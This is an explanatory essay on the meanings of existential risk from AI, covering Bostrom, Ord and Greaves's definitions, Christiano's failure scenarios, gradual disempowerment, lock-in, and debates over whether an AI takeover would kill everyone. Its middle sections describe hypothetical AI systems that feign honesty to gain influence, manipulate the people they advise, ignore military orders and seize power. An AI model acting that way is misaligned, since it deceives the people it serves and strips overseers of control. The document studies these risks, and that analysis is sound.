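# Extinction or permanent loss of control: what "existential risk from AI" means

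## The two meanings of "existential risk"

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI will kill every human or cause some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. Early in the history of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all worried that machines might escape human control. The phrase "existential risk" (x-risk for short) came later, from philosophers who were thinking about nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI. People now use it in two ways. Specialists usually mean the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth, whether or not anyone dies. In looser use, the phrase means only the risk of human extinction. "Doom" and "p(doom)", informal terms for a terrible outcome from AI and its probability, have no agreed definition, so a speaker may have either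 meaning in mind.

Estimates of the risk depend on which meaning is used. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them), responded to a question he was often asked, how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. He gave several probabilities because he thought the question had several versions. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, meaning a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. This included 15 percentage points for takeover by AI that humans build, and 7 for cases where human-built AI does not take over but builds smarter AI that does. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points for deaths from a takeover and 9 for other causes, such as more destructive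 wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years. That total combines the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without a takeover, and 15 for other failures, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

These were one person's guesses, not a current forecast. Christiano told readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures" and added that only the 15% had much to do with his day job. They still illustrate the difference between the two meanings. Half of his 22% takeover probability, 11 percentage points, involves no mass death in that first decade. In those scenarios, AI systems run the world and most people are alive but have permanently lost the ability to steer their common future, a condition called permanent disempowerment. Christiano's p(doom) could therefore be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what "doom" means.

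Even Christiano, who began by separating extinction from bad futures in general, let the words slide. The 9% enters his list as the chance that most humans die for reasons other than a takeover. By the time he adds up the 46%, it has become "additional extinction probability". But most is not all: a war that killed five billion people would belong in the 9% and would leave some three billion alive. Strictly speaking, his list contains no probability of human extinction anywhere. (The sum is also loose about time, since the 22% includes takeovers at some later date and the 46% is supposed to cover ten years. At half a significant figure this hardly matters.)

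### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

The wide meaning goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they reach (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. "Terminal" covers more than death. For a single person, Bostrom's examples were death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, which leaves the prisoner alive but unable to have the sort of life they hoped for. For the whole species, he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that ruled for ten years would be horrible, but it would fall outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

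Bostrom then divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops beyond its present limits. In a shriek, a more advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, such a civilisation slowly loses everything of value. One of his examples of a bang involves a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intellectual ability, that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system, including the person who asked, into a calculator. In one example of a shriek, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals. In another, a small group of people controls the first superintelligence and uses it to impose their own values on the world. A shriek does not require anyone to die.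 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but that figure covered all four kinds, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

Bostrom changed his wording slightly in 2013, defining an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) judged this to be probably the most-cited definition. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers extinction because extinction destroys that potential too. Ord listed three bad futures that humanity could get stuck in: a world without humans, a world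 whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and a dystopia that keeps its civilisation but has "little or no value". He called this "lock-in", meaning that a regime, a set of values or some other state of affairs has become nearly impossible to change.

Both philosophers include outcomes that people survive among existential risks because they measure a disaster by how much of humanity's future it takes away. A permanent worldwide tyranny could take away nearly as much as extinction.

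### Greaves's test

Greaves starts her survey of definitions of "existential risk" with extinction alone. She finds this definition both too broad and too narrow, though it would be far simpler.

Defining existential risk as human extinction is too broad because humanity will die out some day anyway, if only when the universe runs down, and an end after a full and very long history would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. Humans could also disappear by evolving into another species or by giving way to successors they created. If those successors had the intelligence and the capacity for welfare that make humans matter, she argues, their arrival need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. Changing the definition to the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" solves these problems, but the new definition is still too narrow.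 It excludes two cases that people who study existential risk also worry about, a nuclear war after which a few survivors live at subsistence level forever and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

So Greaves turns to value. The most direct proposal is that an existential catastrophe is whatever in fact brings about the loss of a large part of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could then be sure of recognising one when it happened, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may fall. Trivial acts would also qualify by accident. Helping a stranger across the road slightly alters who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later one of those people might found the tyranny. Greaves does not think this is fatal, only a little strange, but it leads her to replace value with expected value, the average worth of the possible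 futures, each weighted by its probability. The test for an event C is then:

E[V] − E[V|C] > α(E[V] − E[V|X])

Here V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value on present evidence, and E[V|C] is its expected value if C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction. In words, C is an existential catastrophe if it would lower the expected value of the future by more than a large fraction of the amount that instant extinction would.

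Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 as things stand, and 0 if humanity dies out today. With α at 50%, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it leaves less than 50. With α at 90%, it has to leave less than 10. Greaves thinks either fraction is reasonable and accepts the vagueness, since the everyday concept is vague in the same way. But the choice matters a good deal for AI. A takeover might leave people alive in a tolerable but diminished world, with a future worth 30. That would count as an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%, so two people could agree on every fact about the takeover and still disagree about whether it was one.

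A stranger consequence is that an almost certain event cannot lower expected value by much, as Greaves also notes in general terms. Suppose a future without a takeover is worth 100 and one with a takeover is worth 20. Somebody who thinks a takeover 10% likely starts from an expected value of 92, and the takeover would lower that by 72, or 78%. Somebody who thinks it 95% likely starts from 24, and the takeover would lower that by only 4, or about 17%. For the second person, the takeover is not an existential catastrophe at either value of α. In the limiting case, a disaster that has already happened and that everybody knows about does not lower expected value at all. Greaves suggests that one reply is to judge such a disaster by the evidence people had before it occurred.

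Greaves has a further reservation, about the vertical bar in E[V|C]. It usually means conditioning, that is, adding C to what one knows and working out the probabilities again. On that reading, merely learning bad news can count as a catastrophe. In her example, a dictatorship takes over the world and advanced AI makes it impossible to remove, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else keeps hoping until the public finds out. Conditioning on the discovery sharply lowers expected value, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe, even though it made the regime no more secure. Greaves prefers an operation called counterfactual imaging, which moves probability only towards what C would cause. Under imaging, the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe but the discovery does not, because learning that the regime is secure does not make it secure.

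"Potential", the word that Bostrom and Ord both chose, can't mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves gives a counterexample she calls "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime rules the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1% chance that people overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as it was before, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. But if life under the regime is worth 0 and an overthrow would restore the full 100, the expected value of the future has fallen from 100 to 1, which is enough to pass the test even with α at 90%.

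The same case shows that "permanent" in Bostrom's definition has to mean something like "very likely to last". If it meant that reversal was impossible, a 1% chance of revolt would disqualify even the worst tyranny imaginable. Extinction itself would hardly qualify, since, as Greaves points out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. Greaves keeps the word in the definition she recommends, but for a different purpose. She wants to exclude a brief episode of suffering so great that it outweighs everything after it, even though life then returns to normal.

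She also considers defining "potential" as how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. She rejects this definition because in many of the scenarios that worry people, humanity doesn't act that wisely. She concludes that potential, sensibly understood, is just expected value.

All this assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, as Greaves openly acknowledges. Some philosophers doubt this because they think people who never exist lose nothing, because they give preventing suffering great priority over happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. For someone who thinks extinction would be an improvement, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, so even an event that changes nothing passes the test. That person might still dread a worldwide tyranny, but would need a different benchmark to express that fear.

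### Cases where the terms come apart

Human extinction, AI takeover and existential catastrophe can each occur without the others. They overlap a great deal, which is probably why people often use the terms interchangeably.

| Case | Every human dies | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power, kill everyone and create nothing of worth | yes | yes | yes |
| A war fought with AI-designed weapons kills everyone, and no AI holds power | yes | no | yes |
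| A few people use AI to make their own tyranny nearly impossible to remove | no | no | yes |
| AI systems seize power and people live on without a say | no | yes | depends on how much the future is still worth |
| AI systems replace humanity and fill the future with flourishing beings | yes | yes | no, according to Greaves |

Greaves means the last row seriously, though many readers will find it perverse. In a footnote she goes further and allows that even if an AI without any feelings took over and humanity went extinct, the result need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, which leaves room for a similar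 view. So a philosopher's low estimate of existential risk does not rule out the deaths of you and your children, if that is your main concern.

### What public statements refer to

The best-known text outside philosophy uses the narrower term, "extinction". It is a one-sentence statement that appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, signed it in May 2023, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On a literal reading, someone who feared only permanent disempowerment had no reason to sign. But the organisers do not seem to have distinguished so sharply between the two meanings. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they used the broader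 term, hoping the statement would bring "AI x-risk" further into respectable discussion.

Later appeals have combined the two outcomes or shifted their emphasis towards loss of control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit superintelligence. The text, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, does not mention anyone dying. Its signatories want the ban to stay until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development will proceed "safely and controllably". The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists more worries, including disempowerment, the erosion of human control and "even the possibility of human extinction".

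Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whom governments asked to review the evidence, treat extinction as one possible result of a wider problem, loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". It reports that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", while others find them implausible. The definition is in one respect looser than permanent disempowerment, because it includes cases where people regain control but with terrible losses, a disaster Bostrom would have called endurable. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, which comes from relying on AI for too many important decisions, and concentrates on the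 active kind.

Literal extinction is still part of the debate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This estimate is for the death of all humans, so it isn't directly comparable with Christiano's 22% or 46%.

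The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of control when a parliamentary committee questioned him on 30 November 2026. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, raised "a new risk of loss of control" from companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham answered with a principle for other nations to adopt, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The release does not mention extinction. A takeover in which nobody died would violate Burnham's principle, but the sentence that the scientists signed in 2023 would not cover it.

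## How people could lose control for good without dying out

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits permanent disempowerment into two conditions: people lose meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to regain it. Both could be true in a populous, prosperous world where parliaments still meet. The first condition is fairly easy to imagine, but most of the dispute is about the second, which is much harder to establish.

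### Christiano's two scenarios

Paul Christiano described two ways of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He wanted them to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers.

The failure in Part I comes from the difference between what people can measure and what they care about, and it doesn't require an AI that wants power. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. The same method can't be used to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between the two tasks because it searches through a huge number of strategies for whatever scores best.

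Suppose a city tells its automated police to reduce complaints and raise the share of residents who report feeling safe. At first, the easiest way to do this may be to prevent crime. More capable AI finds other ways, such as hiding the force's failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing citizens. Officials notice, choose better measures and ban the worst tricks, which works for a while. But the system keeps growing more complex, and eventually people can no longer understand it well enough to repair it. They hand the repairs to AI too, which again pursues something measurable. In the end, any large-scale attempt to fix the problem meets opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

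In Part I of Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like," there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether the world is improving. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano mentions no deaths in this scenario, and humanity even spreads through the stars, but by then its present values are only one force among many and not a particularly strong one.

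Part II adds AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out vast numbers of policies (learned ways of deciding what to do) and keeps those that perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also perform well once it understands its situation, because good work gains it influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. He was worried because influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were able to fake it. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

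These systems behave well at first. If people give more power to the ones that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best strategy for getting power. Now and then something goes badly wrong (an automated company steals money, say) and people deal with it. They may handle these small failures so well that they never get a medium-sized warning. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the systems no longer benefit from behaving well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few failures, which put other systems in unfamiliar conditions, and the failures spread.

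Christiano thought this would probably bring "lots of obvious destruction", but he gave no death toll and did not say that everyone dies. He also described a bloodless version. One day military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but the response runs into the same problem. What separates either version from an ordinary war or accident is the aftermath, in which powerful influence-seeking systems remain and people can't get rid of them. (He called Part I "going out with a whimper" and Part II "going out with a bang", which invites confusion with Bostrom's categories. Bostrom's bang ends intelligent life. Christiano's need not.)

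Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, complained in a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that the wording of Christiano's original draft had led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was relatively low. It was one of several examples he gave of public writing that understated the danger. The journalists' mistake is easy to understand, since even the current text begins by calling the stereotyped catastrophe probably wrong, and Part I describes only a slow decline. But Part II can end in a sudden breakdown, and Christiano wrote that with fast enough progress his expectations would look more like the stereotype.

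### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, left out the influence-seeking AI altogether. Their argument, slightly condensed, goes like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human labour and thought.
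3. AI that does the work better removes that need, and it weakens the deliberate steering as well.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
6. People therefore end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and the loss is effectively irreversible.

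The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI takes over the labour, most people lose their main source of money, and businesses lose much of their reason to produce what people want. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government needs human police, who can refuse an order. The nearest comparison is a state that lives on oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them, but AI systems could keep one in circulation without any human believers.

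This can happen without any AI plotting it, even if each one does exactly what its owner asked. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments.

The fifth premise is less obvious, because people usually expect the state to restrain the market and voters to restrain the state. The standard remedy for lost wages, in which the government taxes the profits from AI and pays everybody an income, would fix the economic problem but make the political one worse. Citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue.

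Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people stay wealthy, crime may fall and public services may improve, but the human share of influence keeps shrinking. In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or because maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive is no longer profitable. In the extreme case, extinction "could plausibly" follow.

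They call the result existential well before that point. Even if life never became worse than it is today, they write, humanity would no longer be able to direct economic resources towards its own ends. Citing Ord, they count this as an enormous loss of potential.

Others doubt that people would last long in such a world, including Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Andrew Critch, whose 2024 estimate Kulveit and colleagues quote, put an additional 50% on humanity gradually ceding control and then dying out through pollution, resource depletion or war. He placed most of that probability in the 2030s, with the last survivors dying in the 2040s. His scenario begins much like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, so readers have to check whether a forecast of gradual disempowerment includes extinction.

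In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and lost jobs, that wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes "unrecoverable collapse". The distinction concerns how the catastrophe happens and leaves open whether anyone survives it.

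Her accumulative route is closer to Christiano's cascade than to the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nothing has to collapse and the economic figures may look very good. The difference affects what people would lose. After a collapse, the survivors might be poor but govern themselves perfectly well, with no working AI left to rule them. In the scenario without a collapse, civilisation runs smoothly but no longer depends on people.

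### Could people take control back?

The last step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the weakest. Their first five premises explain why human influence would shrink, but not why it could never recover.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh all describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. The people in their scenarios mostly look on, although real people have fought back against disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have struck over AI. Jedlička expects similar conflict over AI, perhaps between "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on it and radicals who have lost their work or their autonomy. He also expects the European Union, China and the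 United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, which would make a uniform worldwide slide unlikely.

Jedlička's charge that his opponents ignore resistance is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose remedies such as taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight. They also suggest that AI surveillance and automated forces might stop unrest before it grew into a dangerous revolt. Jedlička knows this passage but considers it peripheral. He has a point, because the passage is short and speculative, and much of their argument depends on it.

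His historical examples don't settle the matter either. He admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. More importantly, striking workers have power because their employers need them, and the worry is about a time when employers don't. Past resistance is therefore better evidence about the early stages of gradual disempowerment than about the late ones. Differences between countries don't settle the matter either. If even one region kept people in charge, the loss wouldn't be global, but that region would have to withstand competition from richer and more automated rivals, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it could.

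Jedlička also doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and settle a society's path permanently, and that control could be lost for good even if people and AI lived together in peace. His critique makes a smooth decline look less likely, but it gives much less reason to think that people could recover from a rough one.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a simpler objection, that a slow-developing problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI if misalignment is not severe. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* on the forum LessWrong, one of them wrote that even if everybody had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems. In these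 problems, each party acts sensibly for itself, but the combined result is bad for everyone. For example, every company might prefer people to stay in charge, but still replace its own managers because its competitors are replacing theirs. Good advice from a loyal AI would not remove that pressure, although it might help the companies reach an enforceable agreement.

Time also helps only if people use it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not, because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge culture. People can tell when they lose a job or a vote, but if AI shifts their tastes and loyalties, they feel only that they want different things now. This argument is hard to test, since a contented population would look the same whether the argument was right or wrong. It also depends on the order of events, because if mass unemployment came before the cultural change, people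 would have plenty to be angry about while they could still act on it.

None of this shows that the loss would be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect that recovery would become harder the longer people waited, but nobody has shown at what point it would become impossible. They think people can still intervene, but say no one has a concrete, plausible plan.

### How lock-in would work

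Work on lock-in makes a stronger case for permanence. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources could become locked in this century, with effects that last indefinitely.

For some time, the claim that societies could stay stable for billions of years had little support. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, described its author's case for the claim as "pretty hand-wavy", and the only technical support it mentioned was a set of informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman set out a fuller argument in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*.

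Regimes have usually ended because rulers died, successors wanted something else, officials disobeyed, or a rival proved stronger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that AI as capable as people could remove most of these causes. A regime could record its aims in great detail, or store AI systems that understand them, and keep many copies. Error correction, which computers use to detect and repair damaged data, would keep the record from changing. The AI systems carrying out those aims would not age, and the regime could check them against the stored originals and replace any that had changed. If the regime also had overwhelming economic and military power, it could suppress rivals and survive natural disasters. The three concluded that such a regime could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

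This is a claim about what would be technically feasible, and it depends on two large conditions. AI systems must reliably keep the aims they start with, and some institution must become too strong for anyone else to remove. A deliberate dictatorship might meet both. Gradual disempowerment fits them less well, because competition drives it and nobody designs the outcome. The companies and governments involved could keep changing forever, but the loss of control might still be permanent if people never again had anything those institutions needed, and so had nothing to bargain with. This is a separate and much less developed argument for permanence.

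People might not know that lock-in had happened. In the hidden dictatorship described earlier, which Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", people organise a resistance movement and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Their hope is rational given what they know, and they may keep it for the rest of human history. An active opposition is therefore poor evidence that people can still regain control, which makes Jedlička's account of resistance less reassuring. In Greaves's story, an inner circle knows the truth. In Part I of Christiano's, there may be no such group, and the last chance to change course could pass without anyone knowing.

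### Rule by AIs and rule by a few people

Greaves's dictators are human, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that much of the debate about AI and power is about power concentrating in a small group like this. They want readers to consider that power might pass to the AI systems themselves. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that institutions serve people partly because they rely on human labour, but expected power to end up with some humans, or with plainly misaligned AIs, rather than everyone being disempowered.

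Most people could lose control for good either to a small group that rules through AI or to AI systems themselves. The causes are nearly opposite, because a small group can rule this way only if the AI obeys, while an AI takeover happens when AI systems have aims of their own. Better methods of making AI obedient would therefore lower the chance of a takeover but might make it easier for a tyrant to rule. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials under firm control would appeal to rulers because they don't build rival power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

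In Christiano's figures, a permanent tyranny run by people would fall outside the 22% for takeover and count among the other failures.

Still, a human tyranny could turn into an AI takeover. In Part I, Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an impact. A dictator who relied on AI for information and advice could end up in the same position, still giving orders and receiving reports of success. By then AI would be in control, and neither the dictator nor the public would know when the change had happened.

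## Whether AIs that seized power would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, expect that an AI takeover would kill everyone. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. That figure is for a takeover and extinction both happening, so if extinction would come through a takeover, they must think the chance that a takeover would kill everyone is at least that high.

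### The argument for extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would still have a reason to kill them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, and living things contain plenty of both. He recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years.

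Soares argued that an AI would harvest the biosphere for energy rather than leave people alone, even though space holds far more energy than the Earth's surface. It could use both, and would harvest the biosphere as long as it got more energy out than it put in. Even an AI that wanted only the sun's energy would kill people, because the Earth would freeze once collectors surrounded the sun.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI covers the planet with data centres and energy plants. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with what people do to orangutans, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Hardly anyone wishes orangutans harm, but people clear their forests because they want the land.

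Soares gave a further reason, unrelated to resources. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thought an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them all indefinitely.

Soares also doubted that people could survive by being useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and the rest are kept because some people like horses. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than people, and reaches a more hopeful result. If the AI robs people without restraint, they flee and its future income falls. Even if people can't flee, the AI takes only part of what they make, and they can force a patient AI to pay for goods in advance by threatening to produce only what they need to live on. But these limits hold only while the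 AI wants what people produce. The model may fit the early years of a takeover, when robots are scarce, but Soares had in mind an AI that could take a person apart and use the atoms to build a better trading partner.

### What it would cost to spare people

In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano agreed that AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people. But he guessed that avoiding this would mean giving up only between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to the AI.

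The figure is so small because nearly all of those resources are in other galaxies. As the universe expands, some galaxies move permanently out of reach, so an AI that delays its growth can reach slightly fewer of them. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by something closer to a month than a year, which is tiny compared with billions of years of expansion.

Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on things they care about only slightly, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI cared about people even that slightly, it would spare them. He could imagine putting the chance of such concern as low as 50%, but not 10%, because nobody understands well enough how an AI's preferences would form to be that confident.

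He also thought that dealing with the danger of a rival superintelligence would take few resources. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent police officers to each human, and reckoned that running them would take few resources compared with feeding the human.

Even so, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, the same proportion as in his 2023 figures for mass death. His main worry was conflict between AI systems, because a delay of a few days matters very little to a whole civilisation but could decide which side in a war ends up with everything. A relatively weak AI might also carry out threats against people, or have no way to make itself safe from them except by killing them. And some AI systems might be impatient, dislike people, or specifically want to turn the Earth into a data centre. He considered each of these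 more likely than Soares's case, in which a wholly indifferent AI kills people for their resources. The argument that sparing people would take few resources is a good answer only to Soares's case.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Soares did not dispute the arithmetic. He said his post dealt only with an indifferent AI, and that a separate argument was needed to show that AI would be indifferent. He thought that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares present this difficulty as one of their two central points. The other is that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

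They give their reasons in another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* People pick up small concerns from whatever they come across, but this may be a human quirk with roots in peer pressure and tribal life. If a young AI did pick some up, they mostly wouldn't expect those concerns to last once it began to reflect and modify itself. A concern that lasted could easily be the wrong kind. Just as nature lovers might well remove parasites from nature if they could, an AI that liked having humans around might alter the humans. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity.

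These examples are stronger evidence for a bad human future than for human extinction. In several of them humans survive, for instance under a frozen moral code from the 2020s or in separate enclosures where they can't hurt one another. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the examples are not predictions and that they think even a small enclosure of happy humans is unlikely. But that conclusion depends on their doubt that AI would care at all, and their examples of distorted caring do little to support that doubt.

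A commenter on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, found a different gap in Christiano's argument. If an AI can reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources is an entire galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would spare people only if it preferred them to that galaxy. The commenter compared this with a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

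Greenblatt replied that he meant another kind of caring, in which the AI gives up a small share of whatever it has. He argued that people often care in this way, and that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics thought this was a peculiarity of human minds that a superintelligence was unlikely to share. They disagree about whether the AI would compare the resources needed to spare humanity with everything it has or with what else it could do with them, so showing that the amount is small doesn't settle the question.

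### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published on Redwood Research's blog, contains the most detailed attempt to turn these arguments into probabilities. These probabilities apply only if misaligned AI has already seized effectively all power, and did not get it by trading with people and largely honouring those trades.

Greenblatt defines extinction and death unusually. He uses "extinction" to mean that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He also counts people as dead if they are altered without informed consent in a way that makes them extremely different people, or that they would consider as bad as dying. If an AI rewired everybody's brain to adore it, he would call that extinction, even though their bodies were still alive. But if people agreed to be uploaded, with the AI scanning their brains and running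 them as software, he would count them as alive.

He began with deaths from industrial expansion, such as those that would follow if AI boiled the oceans. He thought it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He also thought it about 20% likely that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be too impatient, be in a race with other AIs, or never get round to something so unimportant to it. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raised the odds of survival a little, because the AI might care much more about people or might not want rapid growth. He ended with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

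| Cause | Everyone dies | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die |
| AI that actively wants to kill people or do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounded to 25%. (Strictly, the 5% applies only where industry hasn't already killed everyone, so the sum is nearer 23%.) In the other 75% of cases, he estimated that about 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50% of everyone alive. This average covers very different outcomes, since he thought the takeover alone could kill most people or almost no one.

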